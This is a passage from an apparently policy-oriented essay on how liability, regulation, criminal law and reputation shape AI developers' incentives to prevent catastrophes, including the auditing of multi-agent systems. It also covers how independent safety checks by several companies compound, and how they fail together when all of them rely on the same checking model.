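Ramakrishnan thinks that liability alone could make catastrophes harder to prevent. Society depends heavily on developers to find their models' dangers, but a developer that investigates them creates evidence that a plaintiff can use against it, so it has a reason not to look. Punitive damages for near misses would probably make this worse, because a company that disclosed one could owe billions. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to make sure developers look for risks and reduce them.

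These rules don't depend on how much money a company has. If a tool provider must pass an inspection before it can connect to other agents, it has to take the required precautions even if it owns only $2 million. Shavell sees the same advantage, but points out that the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and that a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity.

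Weil doubts that regulators know enough. He argues that they can enforce well-established precautions, but that developers understand the technology better and will look for new precautions only if they might have to pay for the harm they cause. His argument is more persuasive for companies that could pay. For a harm large enough to bankrupt the developer, it may be better to rely on the regulator despite its worse information, because the jury's better information would come too late.

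Auditors of multi-agent systems would have to examine combinations of agents as well as single ones. A market with only 100 agents contains 161,700 possible teams of three, so nobody could test them all by hand. It would be more practical to test the combinations that agents form most often and those with access to something dangerous.

Criminal law has the advantage that executives can go to prison even if their company has no money left. But Keith reports that the panellists warned that criminal liability generally requires a particular state of mind. When a harm results from many companies' decisions, it may be hard to find anyone who had that state of mind.

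### Why companies might be careful anyway

The risk of ruin gives a company a reason to prevent a catastrophe even if no court would hold it liable, but that reason can be too weak. The calculation at the start of this section already assumes that the company loses everything, and the precaution is still worth only $1 million to it. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about a company with less than $1 trillion, which under strict liability has no financial reason to prefer a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster to a 1% risk of a $5 trillion one.

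Executives may also fear for their own lives. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all twenty of a company's executives, and each values avoiding certain death at $100 million and smaller risks in proportion. The precaution would then be worth another $2 million to them, which would triple the company's incentive but leave it far below $100 million. Some executives surely care about other people's lives too, and that concern could matter more than any of these sums. But even they might go ahead if they believed a competitor would otherwise build the same system.

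Reputational harm can affect a company much sooner than a court ruling can. Ramakrishnan quotes Brian Fitzpatrick, who defends class actions in a 2019 book and cites empirical studies in which the reputational harm from a lawsuit deterred companies more than the damages did. Those studies concern ordinary corporate wrongdoing, such as fraud. The pauses of 2026 are more relevant, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped profitable work after incidents that were far from catastrophic. Reputational harm can do part of what Weil wants from punitive damages, and it doesn't require a plaintiff. But a tool provider unknown to the public has little reputation to lose.

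A chain of companies might even be safer than a sole developer, because each company is another chance to catch an error. Suppose a sole developer's checks miss one dangerous error in ten. If four companies each check independently and as well as that developer, only one in 10,000 gets past them all. Even if each company relied on the others so much that it caught only 44% of errors, the four together would still do about as well as the sole developer.

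These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If none of the four can detect just 1% of errors, perhaps because they all use the same model for checking, then at least one error in 100 gets through, a hundred times as many as before. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect their own layers of protection to be sufficient only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons, and they point out that many agents may be copies of one model. They don't estimate how often different companies' checks would miss the same error, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. An operator could improve its chances of catching errors by having a different developer's model, or a person, do at least one of the checks.
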